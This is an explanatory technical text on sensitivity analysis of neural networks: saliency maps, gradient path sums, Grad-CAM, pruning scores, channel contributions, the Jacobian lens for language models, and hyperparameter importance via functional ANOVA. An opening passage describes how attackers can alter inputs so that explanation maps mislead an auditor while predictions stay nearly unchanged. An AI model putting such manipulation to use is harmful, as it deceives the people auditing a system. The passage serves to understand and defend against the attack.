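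$$\|\nabla f(\mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol{\delta}) - \mathbf{m}\|^2 + \lambda\,\big(f(\mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol{\delta}) - f(\mathbf{x})\big)^2$$

The first term pulls the map towards $\mathbf{m}$, the second keeps the output close to its original value, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Within a region where a ReLU network is linear, the gradient doesn't change, so the first term doesn't indicate which way to move the input. The attacker can solve this by replacing ReLU with a smooth approximation during the search, then checking the result on the real network.

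Srinivas and Fleuret cite 2019 papers by Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues and by Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and colleagues as showing that nearly identical images can have arbitrarily different explanations. They also cite experiments by Juyeon Heo and colleagues, who manipulated the network instead of the image. Sarpong and Commey say it is well documented that such attacks can produce arbitrary maps while barely changing the prediction.

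These attacks matter most when someone has a reason to mislead the person reading the map, such as a company that wants to hide its use of a protected characteristic from an auditor. Even without an attacker, an accidental change, such as slightly different image compression, could change the explanation. Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input reduces the effect of small changes. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the two points in the table have smoothed gradients of about (5.1, −3.9) and (4.9, −4.1), so $x_1$ has the larger derivative at both.

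## Sensitivity inside a trained network: layers, feature maps and channels

A saliency map gives one number per pixel for the whole computation from pixel to logit, so it doesn't show which layers or feature maps carried the effect. Finding that out takes two measurements for each internal part: how strongly the part responds to the input, and how strongly the output responds to the part. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) borrows names for the two from neuroscience, where a cell's receptive field is what drives it and its projective field is its effect on the cells after it. Either can be large while the other is zero. For example, a neuron can respond strongly to a pixel even though no later layer gives the neuron any weight.

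### The input gradient as a sum over paths

The chain rule connects the two measurements. If $h_1, h_2, \dots$ are the neurons of one hidden layer, then

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}$$

Each term is the output's response to one neuron times that neuron's response to the input. In the small network at (3, 1), the sums inside the neurons are 5 and 1, so both neurons are on and the output is 13. A small rise in $x_1$ raises $h_1$ by twice as much, and $h_1$ has an output weight of 3, so the path through $h_1$ contributes 2 × 3 = 6. The path through $h_2$ contributes 1 × (−2) = −2. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is therefore 6 − 2 = 4.

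| At (3, 1) | Through $h_1$ | Through $h_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative for $x_1$ | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Derivative for $x_2$ | −3 | −2 | −5 |
| Gradient times input, both inputs added | 15 | −8 | 7 |
| Hidden value times output weight | 15 | −2 | 13 |

Paths can cancel in the total. If $h_1$ had an output weight of 1 instead of 3, the two paths from $x_1$ would contribute 2 and −2. The derivative would be zero and $x_1$ would appear dark in a saliency map, although both neurons respond to $x_1$ and the output responds to both neurons.

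In a deeper network, a path runs through one neuron in every layer, so three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons give a billion paths from each input. Grouping these paths by the neuron they pass through in one chosen layer leaves 1,000 terms, but this works only if every path crosses that layer. Many modern networks, including ResNet-50, have skip connections that carry values around a group of layers. A sum over a layer inside the group leaves out the paths that go around it, while a sum over the values after the two routes rejoin includes them.

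### How a layer responds to one pixel

Miao and Matveev, whose diabetes network had only eight inputs, also measured how the layers of a large image network respond to individual pixels. They used VGG-16, which has five blocks of convolutional layers, each followed by pooling. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and it classified 84.9% of the test images correctly. They then changed one colour value of one pixel by $\varepsilon$ and compared the size of each block's output before and after:

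$$s_i = \lVert B_q(\mathbf{x} + \varepsilon\,\mathbf{e}_i)\rVert - \lVert B_q(\mathbf{x})\rVert$$

Here $B_q(\mathbf{x})$ is the list of all the values block $q$ produces, and the double bars denote length, the square root of the sum of squares. Repeating this for every pixel and colour gives three maps per block.

For the airplane images Miao and Matveev show, the red, green and blue maps differed clearly in the first block but looked much alike in the fourth. The values also shrank with depth. The maps have a scale of 1 for the first two blocks, 0.1 for the next two and 0.01 for the last. Miao and Matveev conclude that the early layers capture colour, edges and corners, that later ones process shape and texture, and that adding more deep layers may be ineffective because so little sensitivity remains there. They also warn that the maps support few firm conclusions.

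The warning is justified, because a difference of lengths can miss a change. At (3, 3) in the small network, both hidden neurons have the value 3. Raising $x_2$ by 0.1 changes them to 2.9 and 3.1. The length of the pair rises by only 0.002, so this measure makes the layer look almost insensitive to $x_2$, even though both neurons have changed by 0.1 and the output has dropped from 3 to 2.5. Taking the length of the difference, $\lVert B_q(\mathbf{x} + \varepsilon\,\mathbf{e}_i) - B_q(\mathbf{x})\rVert$, would give 0.14 and avoid the problem.

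The same flaw weakens the conclusion about colour. Suppose a block outputs (3, 3), adding red changes the output to (4, 3), and adding green changes it to (3, 4). The length of the output rises to 5 in both cases, so the red and green maps would be identical even though the block separates the two colours perfectly.

Comparing blocks by size is also a problem because the scale of a block's output is partly arbitrary. Multiplying the weights and biases of a block's last layer by 10 and dividing the weights of the next layer by 10 would leave every prediction the same, since ReLU and max pooling scale with their inputs, but the block's measured sensitivity would be ten times as large. The hundredfold drop from the first block to the last could therefore reflect the scale of the weights. Dividing the length of the difference by the length of the original output would remove this ambiguity.

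Even a genuine drop in sensitivity would not show that deep layers are ineffective. Changing one pixel should barely affect a good airplane classifier's output, and pooling is partly meant to discard such changes. Testing the claim would require training a shallower network and comparing its accuracy.

The diabetes network shows more clearly how an input's influence on a layer can differ from its influence on the output. Miao and Matveev computed Sobol indices for both the network's first hidden layer and its prediction. Blood pressure and insulin had a very large influence on the hidden layer but a much weaker one on the prediction, while glucose, BMI and age were important for both.

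### Dividing the variance of an activation

In *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025) apply several augmentations to images at once, which is a more natural disturbance than changing one pixel. Augmentations are alterations such as rotation, blurring or a shift in colour, which engineers normally use to enlarge a training set. Each neuron's activation varies across the altered copies, and Sobol indices divide that variance among the augmentations. They analyse the image classifiers AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 in this way.

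There are only a few inputs, and the experimenter can vary them independently, as with the brightness, rotation and tilt of the weld images. For inputs that depend on each other, Kharyuk and colleagues also use Shapley effects, which always add up to the total variance. If the inputs are independent, a Shapley effect splits each interaction equally among the inputs involved. In the earlier example $y = x_1x_2$, each input gets 0.5, halfway between its first-order and total indices.

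An index for an activation still describes only how that activation responds. Suppose two neurons are always on, and brightness $b$ and rotation $r$ vary independently with a variance of 1:

$$h_1 = 2b + r, \qquad h_2 = b + 2r, \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2 = -3r$$

Brightness accounts for 80% of the variance of $h_1$ and 20% of that of $h_2$, but for none of the variance of the output.

Kharyuk and colleagues therefore add a test that involves the output. They switch off the activations that are sensitive to a given augmentation and look at how the predictions change. In one version, they first use the final layer to find classes that are sensitive to an augmentation, then check whether damaging earlier layers makes the network predict those classes more often. Such a bias would link the internal indices to the network's behaviour, which the indices alone can't do.

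### Grad-CAM's channel weights

Grad-CAM, the heatmap method that earlier came up in connection with logits and probabilities, starts from the other end. It measures how a class's logit $z_c$ responds to each feature map in a convolutional layer, usually the last. If $A_{k,p}$ is the value of map $k$ at position $p$ and the map has $N$ positions, the weight of the map is its average derivative:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A_{k,p}}$$

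The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

$$M_p = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A_{k,p}\Big)$$

Suppose there are two feature maps with two positions each. The first has values (4, 0) and derivatives (3, 1), so its weight, the mean of its derivatives, is 2. The second has values (1, 2) and derivatives (−1, −1), so its weight is −1. The weighted sum is 8 − 1 = 7 at the first position and 0 − 2 = −2 at the second. Setting the negative value to zero gives the heatmap (7, 0).

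Multiplying each value by its own derivative instead would give 11 and −2. The results differ because of the averaging, which can also cancel a map's contribution entirely. A feature map with derivatives of 3 and −3 gets a weight of 0, even if the logit depends strongly on where in the image its feature appears. Averaging does no harm in the last convolutional layer of a network like ResNet-50. That network averages each final feature map and then computes the logits with a single weighted sum, so the derivative is the same at every position in a map.

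The weights are sensitivities, but the heatmap multiplies them by activations, so it is closer to a map of contributions relative to a reference of zero. Setting negative values to zero discards evidence against the class. The heatmap is also coarse, since ResNet-50's last feature maps have only 7 by 7 positions for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each value depends on an area much larger than the 32 by 32 pixels it covers in the displayed heatmap, so the evidence behind a bright cell may lie outside that cell.

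### Estimating the effect of removing a feature map

An engineer who wants a smaller network needs to know which feature maps it can lose. Removing a map means setting its values to zero, so each value $A_{k,p}$ changes by $-A_{k,p}$. The first-order estimate of the change in the training loss $L$ is

$$\Delta L_k \approx -\sum_p A_{k,p}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{k,p}}$$

One backward pass gives this for every map in the network.

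Removal is a large change, though, and the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the correct output of the small network at (3, 1) is 12 and the loss is the squared error, which is currently 1. Treating each hidden neuron as a feature map with one position gives:

| Part removed | New output | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | −2 | −30 | +195 |
| $h_2$ | 15 | +4 | +8 |

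The estimate for $h_1$ has the wrong sign and is also impossible, because a squared error of 1 can't fall by 30. The derivative reflects only that the output is slightly too high, so lowering it looks like an improvement. The absolute values still rank $h_1$ as more important, which is what matters for pruning. If the correct output were exactly 13, both estimates would be zero, so analysts average the absolute scores over many examples.

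Pavlo Molchanov and colleagues proposed this score in 2016 for pruning convolutional networks. They tested it on large networks adapted to classify bird and flower species, and it worked better than choosing maps by the size of their filter weights or by their average activation. They alternated pruning with further training, which is sensible if the aim is a small network, but it means that the remaining maps could compensate for the removed ones, as with the retrained diabetes networks.

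### Splitting the gradient by channel

Melander and colleagues use the same quantities to explain a network rather than shrink it. Their method, CODEC (contribution decomposition), looks for groups of channels that act together. They found that activation times gradient tended to be noisy when computed at a single point, so they apply integrated gradients to hidden values, using ten steps and the largest logit as the target. They then sum each channel's contributions over all positions to get one number per channel and image. They did this for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images at layers throughout ResNet-50.

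After ReLU, an activation is never negative, but its contribution can be. In the first table, for example, $h_2$ has a value of 1 and contributes −2. At every layer, fewer channels had a sizeable contribution than a sizeable activation, and the contributions were concentrated in fewer channels in deeper layers. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions tended to have large negative ones elsewhere in the same image. This tendency was weaker in later layers, where channels contributed more consistently for or against the prediction.

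Melander and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each image's list of contributions from a few recurring patterns, which they call modes. The autoencoder accounted for about 85% of the variance on average. Although it never received the class labels, many of its modes were active mainly for images of one class.

Switching off the channels in a mode tests whether they matter. For the class "black widow", removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes most correlated with the class, greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the selected channels produced a network that recognised little besides black widows. Across all 1,000 classes, the network stopped recognising a class after fewer channels were removed when they were chosen by contribution rather than by activation. The same approach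 worked less well on a vision transformer.

These removals are better evidence than the gradients, since they change the network and observe the result. But Melander and colleagues picked the modes using the same validation images they drew their test samples from, so the effects may be somewhat smaller on new images. This overlap shouldn't favour contributions over activations, because both rankings had the same advantage.

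CODEC also splits the saliency map itself. For a mode $m$, it keeps only the terms of the path sum that pass through the selected channels $c$, at any position $p$:

$$A_i^{(m)} = \sum_{c \in m}\sum_p \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_{c,p}}\,\frac{\partial h_{c,p}}{\partial x_i}$$

Selecting every channel in a layer that all paths cross would give the ordinary input gradient. Multiplying each $A_i^{(m)}$ by the pixel value $x_i$ produces an image showing which parts of the input the mode uses. For two modes associated with violins, these images highlighted features such as shiny wood and hands in photographs from different classes.

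Melander and colleagues state that summing this picture recovers the mode's contribution, but this is exact only if biases contribute nothing. In the first table, the picture for $h_1$ sums to 15, which equals its contribution. The picture for $h_2$ sums to −8, but its contribution is −2. The difference comes from the neuron's bias, as it did for gradient times input at (2, 2).

### Reading a language model's activations as words

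Derivatives between layers can be used to attach words to a language model's internal state, which isn't possible in an image classifier. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer takes as input and adds to. After the last layer, a fixed matrix $W_U$ turns this list into a logit for every possible next token, but a list from a middle layer can't be translated so directly.

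Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, supply one with what they call the Jacobian lens. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at token $t$, they average its effect on the final layer at the same token and all later ones, over about a thousand texts of 128 tokens:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

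They then use this one matrix in place of all the remaining layers:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The result is a ranked list of tokens that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce now or later. (For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they study most, they stop one layer short of the end because the last layer can add noise.)

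Two older methods have the same form. The logit lens applies $W_U$ directly to the middle layer, without the Jacobian. The tuned lens uses a separate map for each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction. Gurnee and colleagues compared all three on six sets of prompts that require an intermediate concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered this concept most reliably on every set, even though it was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. The tuned lens tended to produce the answer instead of the intermediate concept.

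For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens lists "spider" in the middle layers. To test whether the model uses this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's components along the lens directions for "spider" and "ant" and left the rest unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such prompts, the swap produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

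They also checked whether these directions matter more than others that carry the same concept. They estimated a direction for each hidden concept without the lens, then split it into a part made of up to 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part held only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder.

Some of that gap follows from the definition, since the lens picks out directions that move the output on average. The spider result is harder to explain this way. A direction defined by its effect on the word "ant" changed the answer to "6", and it did so earlier in the network than swapping the answers themselves did. The model therefore seems to have used the animal to work out the number.

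However, the activation for a word in the lens's list can affect the output in one task and have no visible effect in another. When the model was given a passage in Spanish, the lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in four different tasks. Replacing it with "French" changed the answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo when the model was asked for a famous author in the passage's language. When the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish after the replacement.

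The lens is also limited to concepts expressed by a single token, and its lists are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers lack such concepts or the lens fails to detect them.

### What the average keeps and loses

Averaging derivatives preserves effects that are consistent across texts, but effects with opposite signs cancel. Suppose one direction in the residual stream raises a word's logit by 1 per unit in every text, while another raises it by 5 in half of the texts and lowers it by 5 in the rest. The averages are 1 and 0, so the lens misses the second direction even though its effect in each text is larger. The mean derivative of $X_1^2$ was zero for the same reason.

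Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, turn this into an exact statement. For any direction $\mathbf{v}$ of length 1, the strength of the averaged response is a product of three factors:

$$\lVert J\mathbf{v}\rVert = \rho_c(\mathbf{v})\,\rho_\tau(\mathbf{v})\,a(\mathbf{v})$$

The magnitude $a$ is the average size of the response, regardless of its direction. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ measures how closely the responses at different later tokens agree, and the context coherence $\rho_c$ measures how closely the responses in different texts agree. Both range from 0 to 1. In the example, the first direction has magnitude 1 and context coherence 1, and the second has magnitude 5 and context coherence 0.

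By this account, the lens should pick up a document's topic, which has a similar effect for many tokens, and miss grammatical information that changes with every word. None of the three factors depends on how much the activations vary along a direction, which fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the lens directions never explain more than 10% of the activations' variance.

Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on small two-layer transformers trained to predict sequences generated by three hidden variables. They could set how long each variable persisted, how fast it cycled, and how consistently the tokens revealed it. The lens generally ranked the variables in the predicted order. When the variables differed only in how fast they cycled, the order was right in every training run for one layer and in all but one for the other. Context coherence fitted the theory less well, with a much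 higher value in the transformers for a variable that should have had a coherence of 0, although the order was still right. The identity holds for any network, but whether it explains the words found in large language models is untested. Ostrow and colleagues also show that the averaged Jacobian can look quite unlike the individual Jacobians in four open language models.

The lens also applies its average slope to the whole activation, though a slope is generally accurate only for small changes. Take the saturated function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - h)$, and suppose $h$ is 0.5 in half the texts and 2 in the other half. The slopes are 1 and 0, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by $h$ gives 0.25 and 1, while the true values are 0.5 and 1. The first estimate is half what it should be, and the second is right only by coincidence. A ranking of words can still be correct if these errors affect all words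 about equally, but that isn't guaranteed.

Computing a separate Jacobian for each input avoids the averaging. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) does this for the open model Llama 3.2 3B. Gurnee and colleagues say that such a Jacobian, computed with parts of the calculation held fixed, reproduces the model's output exactly. However, each Jacobian describes only one prompt, so it can't provide a single dictionary of directions that works for every text.

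*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses the lens to compare versions of the open model Olmo-3-7b. It fits the lens to the base version, then applies it to that version and three later ones that had further training. The paper treats the resulting word lists as descriptions, not as evidence that the model uses the information. It didn't refit the lens after each stage of training. Since the Jacobian describes the layers after an activation, and further training changes those layers, some of the differences between versions could come from an outdated lens.

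## Varying the design of a convolutional network

Sensitivity analysis can also measure how design choices, such as the size and number of filters, affect a convolutional network's accuracy on test data. Engineers call these choices hyperparameters, to distinguish them from the weights that training sets. Removing a feature map from a trained network tests only that network, but testing a change in design requires training a new one. Input gradients don't measure the effect of such changes, and accuracy can't be differentiated with respect to a choice between two activation functions.

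### One component at a time

In *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wallace (2015) studied a small CNN that classifies sentences. The network's accuracies are now dated, but the design of the experiment is still useful.

The network represents each word as a row of 300 numbers, so a sentence becomes a grid with one row per word. Each filter covers whole rows, and its height is the number of neighbouring words it covers. On a sentence of seven words, a filter of height 3 has five positions and produces a feature map with five values. 1-max pooling keeps only the largest of them, and a final layer turns the values kept from all the filters into class probabilities.

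The starting configuration had filters of heights 3, 4 and 5, with 100 feature maps for each height. It used ReLU, 1-max pooling and a dropout rate of 0.5, which randomly sets half of the pooled values to zero during training to discourage overfitting. Zhang and Wallace changed one component at a time and kept the rest fixed. They evaluated each setting on nine datasets by ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the sentences into ten parts and tests each part with a network trained on the other nine. They repeated this ten times, so each setting required training 100 networks per dataset.

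To test filter height, they gave the network filters of a single height. The table shows the mean accuracy on three of the datasets.

| Filter height (words) | Movie reviews (MR) | Questions (TREC) | Customer reviews (CR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.85% | 85.82% | 80.15% |
| 3 | 80.48% | 91.21% | 81.01% |
| 7 | 81.65% | 90.77% | 82.16% |
| 30 | 80.91% | 89.90% | 83.01% |

The poor results for height 1 make sense because each filter covers only one word and pooling keeps only the filter's largest value. Shuffling the words of a sentence therefore can't change the prediction, so "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" get the same one.

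The best filter height depends on the dataset. It was 7 for the movie reviews and 3 for the questions, while accuracy on the customer reviews was still rising at 30, the largest height tried. Zhang and Wallace's figures give little support to their suggestion that datasets with longer sentences, like the customer reviews, may need taller filters. The customer reviews average 19 words per sentence, about the same as the movie reviews, and the best height was 7 for another dataset with sentences of up to 120 words.

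### How much accuracy varies when nothing changes

Two training runs of the same design give different networks, because the initial weights, the order of the examples and the dropout are all random. A difference between two designs means little unless it is larger than this variation. Zhang and Wallace therefore repeated the cross-validation of their starting configuration 100 times, with the data split into the same ten parts each time. They report that mean accuracy varied by up to 1.5 points, although their table shows 1.6 for the customer reviews. On a dataset of ironic comments, for which they measured AUC instead of accuracy, the score varied by 3.4 points.

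On the movie reviews, the accuracy of the unchanged configuration ranged from 80.69% to 81.56%, a spread of 0.87 points. The next table compares this spread with the effect of each component on the same dataset.

| What changed | Lowest mean | Highest mean | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter height, from 1 to 30 | 77.85% | 81.65% | 3.80 |
| Max pooling, from blocks of 3 values to the whole map | 79.75% | 81.28% | 1.53 |
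| Feature maps per height, from 10 to 2,000 | 80.47% | 81.41% | 0.94 |
| Feature maps per height, from 50 to 2,000 | 81.17% | 81.41% | 0.24 |
| Dropout rate, from 0 to 0.9 | 80.70% | 81.33% | 0.63 |
| Dropout rate, from 0 to 0.7 | 81.16% | 81.33% | 0.17 |
| Activation function (ReLU, tanh or none) | 81.16% | 81.30% | 0.14 |

The differences made by filter height and pooling clearly exceed 0.87 points, and the difference made by the number of feature maps only just does. But 0.87 is a strict threshold for this table because it is the range of 100 single results, while each mean in the table averages ten, which removes much of the randomness. The paper's later tables provide a better threshold. Several of them repeat the starting configuration with ten new runs each, and these five means for the movie reviews range from 81.16% to 81.33%. Differences well above 0.17 points are therefore probably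 real, at least for these sentences. Too few feature maps or a dropout rate of 0.9 does some harm, but the choice between the three activation functions makes no detectable difference.

That last result doesn't hold on every dataset. On the customer reviews, using no activation function gave 84.55% and ReLU gave 83.83%, a gap of 0.72 points, while the repeated means of the starting configuration differed by only 0.12 points. On the irony data, tanh beat ReLU by 1.16 points, but about half of that lead was due to chance. The ReLU network is the starting configuration, and its average over 100 repetitions was 0.61 points higher than its average in this comparison.

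Zhang and Wallace conclude that 1-max pooling beats every alternative. In their tables, it ties with one alternative and loses to another by 0.02 points, but none was meaningfully better and some were far worse. Averaging each feature map instead of taking its maximum reduced accuracy on the questions from about 91.5% to 83.3%. They also conclude that regularisation, meaning dropout and a limit on the size of the final layer's weights, has little effect. This is fair for moderate dropout rates on most of the datasets.

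Because the ten parts of the dataset stayed fixed, the repetitions show how much the training varies but not how much the result depends on which sentences are in the dataset. A difference that appears in every repetition on these movie reviews could still disappear on new ones.

### Effects that depend on other choices

All of these effects start from one configuration, and a component may have a different effect when the others change. Zhang and Wallace checked this in one case by repeating the dropout test with 500 feature maps per height instead of 100. They describe the effect of dropout as almost the same. On SST-1, a sentiment dataset with finer-grained labels, it wasn't:

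| | Dropout 0.5 | Dropout 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 feature maps | 47.09% | 45.85% |
| 500 feature maps | 46.80% | 47.05% |

Compared with the top-left entry, adding feature maps lowers the score by 0.29 points and raising the dropout rate lowers it by 1.24. If these effects added up, doing both would give 45.56%. It gives 47.05%, because heavy dropout lowers the smaller network's score but not the larger one's. Varying one component at a time can't detect this interaction.

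In *A Sensitivity Analysis of Attention-Gated Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested their network with two activation functions and found that large filters reduced accuracy more with one than with the other.

Testing every combination of design choices takes far more runs than varying one choice at a time. Zhang and Wallace tried nine filter heights, eight numbers of feature maps, seven activation functions and six dropout rates. That makes 30 settings to test separately, or 3,024 combinations. One ten-fold cross-validation on SST-1 took them about an hour. At that speed, repeating each test ten times would take 12.5 days for the 30 settings and almost three and a half years for all the combinations.

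### Functional ANOVA

Functional analysis of variance (functional ANOVA) applies the variance decomposition used for Sobol indices to design choices, so the share of variance due to a single choice is its first-order Sobol index.

The four SST-1 results are enough to show the calculation. Their mean is 46.70. Averaged over both dropout rates, the networks with 100 feature maps score 0.23 below this mean and those with 500 score 0.23 above it. This is the main effect of the number of feature maps. The main effect of dropout is 0.25 either way. The interaction is whatever remains in each cell. In the top left, for example,

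$$47.09 - 46.70 + 0.23 - 0.25 = 0.37$$

The remainder has the same size in the other three cells. Squaring the three effects gives variances of about 0.05, 0.06 and 0.14. The number of feature maps accounts for 21% of the variance, dropout for 24%, and their interaction for 55%.

When a network has many design choices, most combinations never get trained. In *An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance*, Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2014) fill the gaps with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. They train it on existing results to predict performance from the settings. Each tree divides the possible settings into boxes and predicts one constant value per box, so averaging its predictions over the other settings only requires weighting each box's value by its size. The resulting shares of variance are calculated from the forest, so they describe the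 real networks only as far as the forest predicts their performance well.

Hutter and colleagues tested this on a program that finds topics in text, for which results existed for all 288 combinations of three settings. The forest's averages, estimated from a random 100 of these, closely matched the true ones. The batch size, the number of documents processed at a time, accounted for 65% of the variance in the quality of the topics. Another 18% came from its interaction with a setting that controls how quickly the program forgets earlier documents; this setting mattered much more for small batches. For running time, the forgetting setting accounted for 54% of the variance and batch size for 21%.

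As with other Sobol indices, the shares depend on the range of settings. In the movie-review table, adding a dropout rate of 0.9 more than triples the apparent effect of dropout. A few combinations with extremely high errors can also dominate the variance. *Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2019) found very small shares for every individual setting for this reason, and it recommends using only the best configurations. Hutter and colleagues similarly suggest treating every result worse than some threshold as equal to the threshold. For one optimisation program, single settings explained 55% of the variance overall but only 5% of the variance in improvements over the default configuration, and most of the important settings were best left at their defaults.

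The averages computed in functional ANOVA show whether to raise or lower a setting, and Hutter and colleagues plot them for this reason. *From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis* (2025) objects that functional ANOVA doesn't tell the user which direction to choose, but this is true only of the variance shares calculated from those averages.

### Larger grids and newer networks

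Trying every combination of settings is feasible for a small enough network. Hudson, van den Hoogen and Atzmueller (2024), in *Finding One's Bearings in the Hyperparameter Landscape*, use seven datasets to analyse all 12,960 combinations of seven settings for a CNN that detects damaged machine bearings from their vibrations. The width of the filters in the first layer and the number of filters in the later layers mattered most.

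They also measured how often changing one setting changes the best value of another. Starting from every combination of settings, they chose the best value for setting B, then the best value for setting A, and checked whether the best value for B had changed. An engineer can use these frequencies to decide which setting to tune first. In their earlier work, tuning one setting at a time in the suggested order gave better networks than using a random or reversed order.

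The best filter width varied between datasets, and wide filters often performed best. Earlier researchers had suggested that wide filters help by removing high-frequency noise. Hudson and colleagues tested this idea by removing the high frequencies from one dataset before training, and concluded that noise was not the main reason. A sensitivity analysis of the design can show that a choice matters but not why, so it could not have settled the question.

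*Design Choices That Matter* (Gholami Shiri, Tuba and colleagues, 2026) applies functional ANOVA to larger image networks that label satellite and aerial photographs. The first comparison covers 48 CNN-based models, which differ in architecture, in whether training updated the whole pretrained network or only its last layer, and in whether the network or a separate tree-based classifier made the final prediction. The 20 models in the second comparison include transformers, and they differ in architecture and in whether they started from pretrained or random weights. Each comparison uses seven datasets.

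A single choice accounted for most of the variance, sometimes more than 80%, but which choice mattered most changed with the dataset. In the second comparison, the starting weights mattered most for two datasets of 2,100 and 3,000 images, and the architecture mattered most for two datasets of 590,326 images. Gholami Shiri and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to properties like dataset size and image resolution. Pretraining plausibly matters more when there is little data, but size can't be the whole explanation, because the results for a dataset of 3,341 images were closer to those for one of 109,151 than to those for the one of 3,000. Gholami Shiri and colleagues acknowledge that seven datasets are too few for firm statistics.

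A share of the variance also doesn't show how large the variance is, so a design choice can account for most of a variance that is too small to matter. In the first comparison, architecture was especially important for the smallest dataset, with 216 images, yet all 48 models had similar scores on it.

Run-to-run variation is a problem here too. Gholami Shiri and colleagues use one score per model and dataset, so the analysis can't distinguish a true interaction from random variation in training. In the second comparison, the interaction between architecture and starting weights had a share of 8–20%, some of which could be noise. Repeating each training run, as Zhang and Wallace did, would separate the interaction from the noise.

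Researchers also apply this calculation to other current designs. *Leveraging AutoML for Sustainable Deep Learning* (2026) applies it to a ResNet that replaces multiplications with bit shifts, which take less computation, and analyses the error and the carbon emissions separately. *This is SParTA* (2026) applies it to 30 versions of a transformer that classifies jets of particles from collisions, and calculates the shares directly, without a random forest. Six of the 36 combinations in the full grid are missing, and one width was always three or four times another, so the shares of those two widths overlap. This is the problem of correlated inputs again, but here the analyst can avoid it by training the missing combinations and choosing the widths independently.

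## What a network's sensitivities say about the world

People often compute a network's sensitivities to learn about the thing it predicts, such as electricity demand or the weather. To do this, they must infer from the output's sensitivity to $x$ that the quantity the network predicts depends on $x$. Accurate predictions alone don't justify this inference.

Suppose two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are equal in every example, and the correct output $y$ equals both. These three networks all fit the data perfectly:

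| Network | Gradient | Output at (2, 2) | Output at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f = x_1$ | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| $f = x_2$ | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| $f = 10x_1 - 9x_2$ | (10, −9) | 2 | 11 |

In the third network, raising $x_2$ lowers the output. The components of each network's gradient add up to 1, because in the data both inputs rise together, and $y$ rises by 1 when each of them rises by 1. The data determine the gradient only along the directions in which the inputs vary, and $x_1$ never rises while $x_2$ stays the same.

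The three networks make different predictions away from the data, unlike networks that differ only by a function added to every logit. Running them on (2, 1) would distinguish them, but it wouldn't show which one is right, because no example shows what $y$ would be there.

Inputs that are almost equal cause a similar problem. Suppose $x_2$ has a standard deviation of 1, $x_1$ differs from it by an independent amount with a standard deviation of 0.01, and $y$ contains noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 1,000 examples, a linear regression estimates the sum of the two derivatives with a standard error of 0.016, but the standard error for the derivative with respect to $x_1$ alone is 1.6.

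The gradient a network ends up with can still depend on its starting weights. If the network is just $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and the inputs are always equal, each step of plain gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays fixed. If the weights must sum to 1 to fit the data, starting weights of 0.3 and −0.1 become 0.7 and 0.3. With a little weight decay, both weights end up close to 0.5 wherever they start.

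This limits what an analyst can learn by retraining a network and checking whether its sensitivities stay the same. If they change, the data did not determine them, but even if they stay the same, the training method may be the reason. With weight decay, every retrained network would divide the effect equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$, even if $y$ depended on $x_1$ alone.

### Electricity demand and retrained networks

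The neural network for Madrid's electricity demand is a good example of one whose sensitivities can be taken as evidence about the world. The derivative of predicted demand with respect to temperature is negative in winter and positive in summer, as expected, and a simple scatterplot of demand against temperature shows the same pattern. The two inputs also vary fairly independently, since hot and cold spells both include weekdays and weekends, and the data cover almost 2,000 days.

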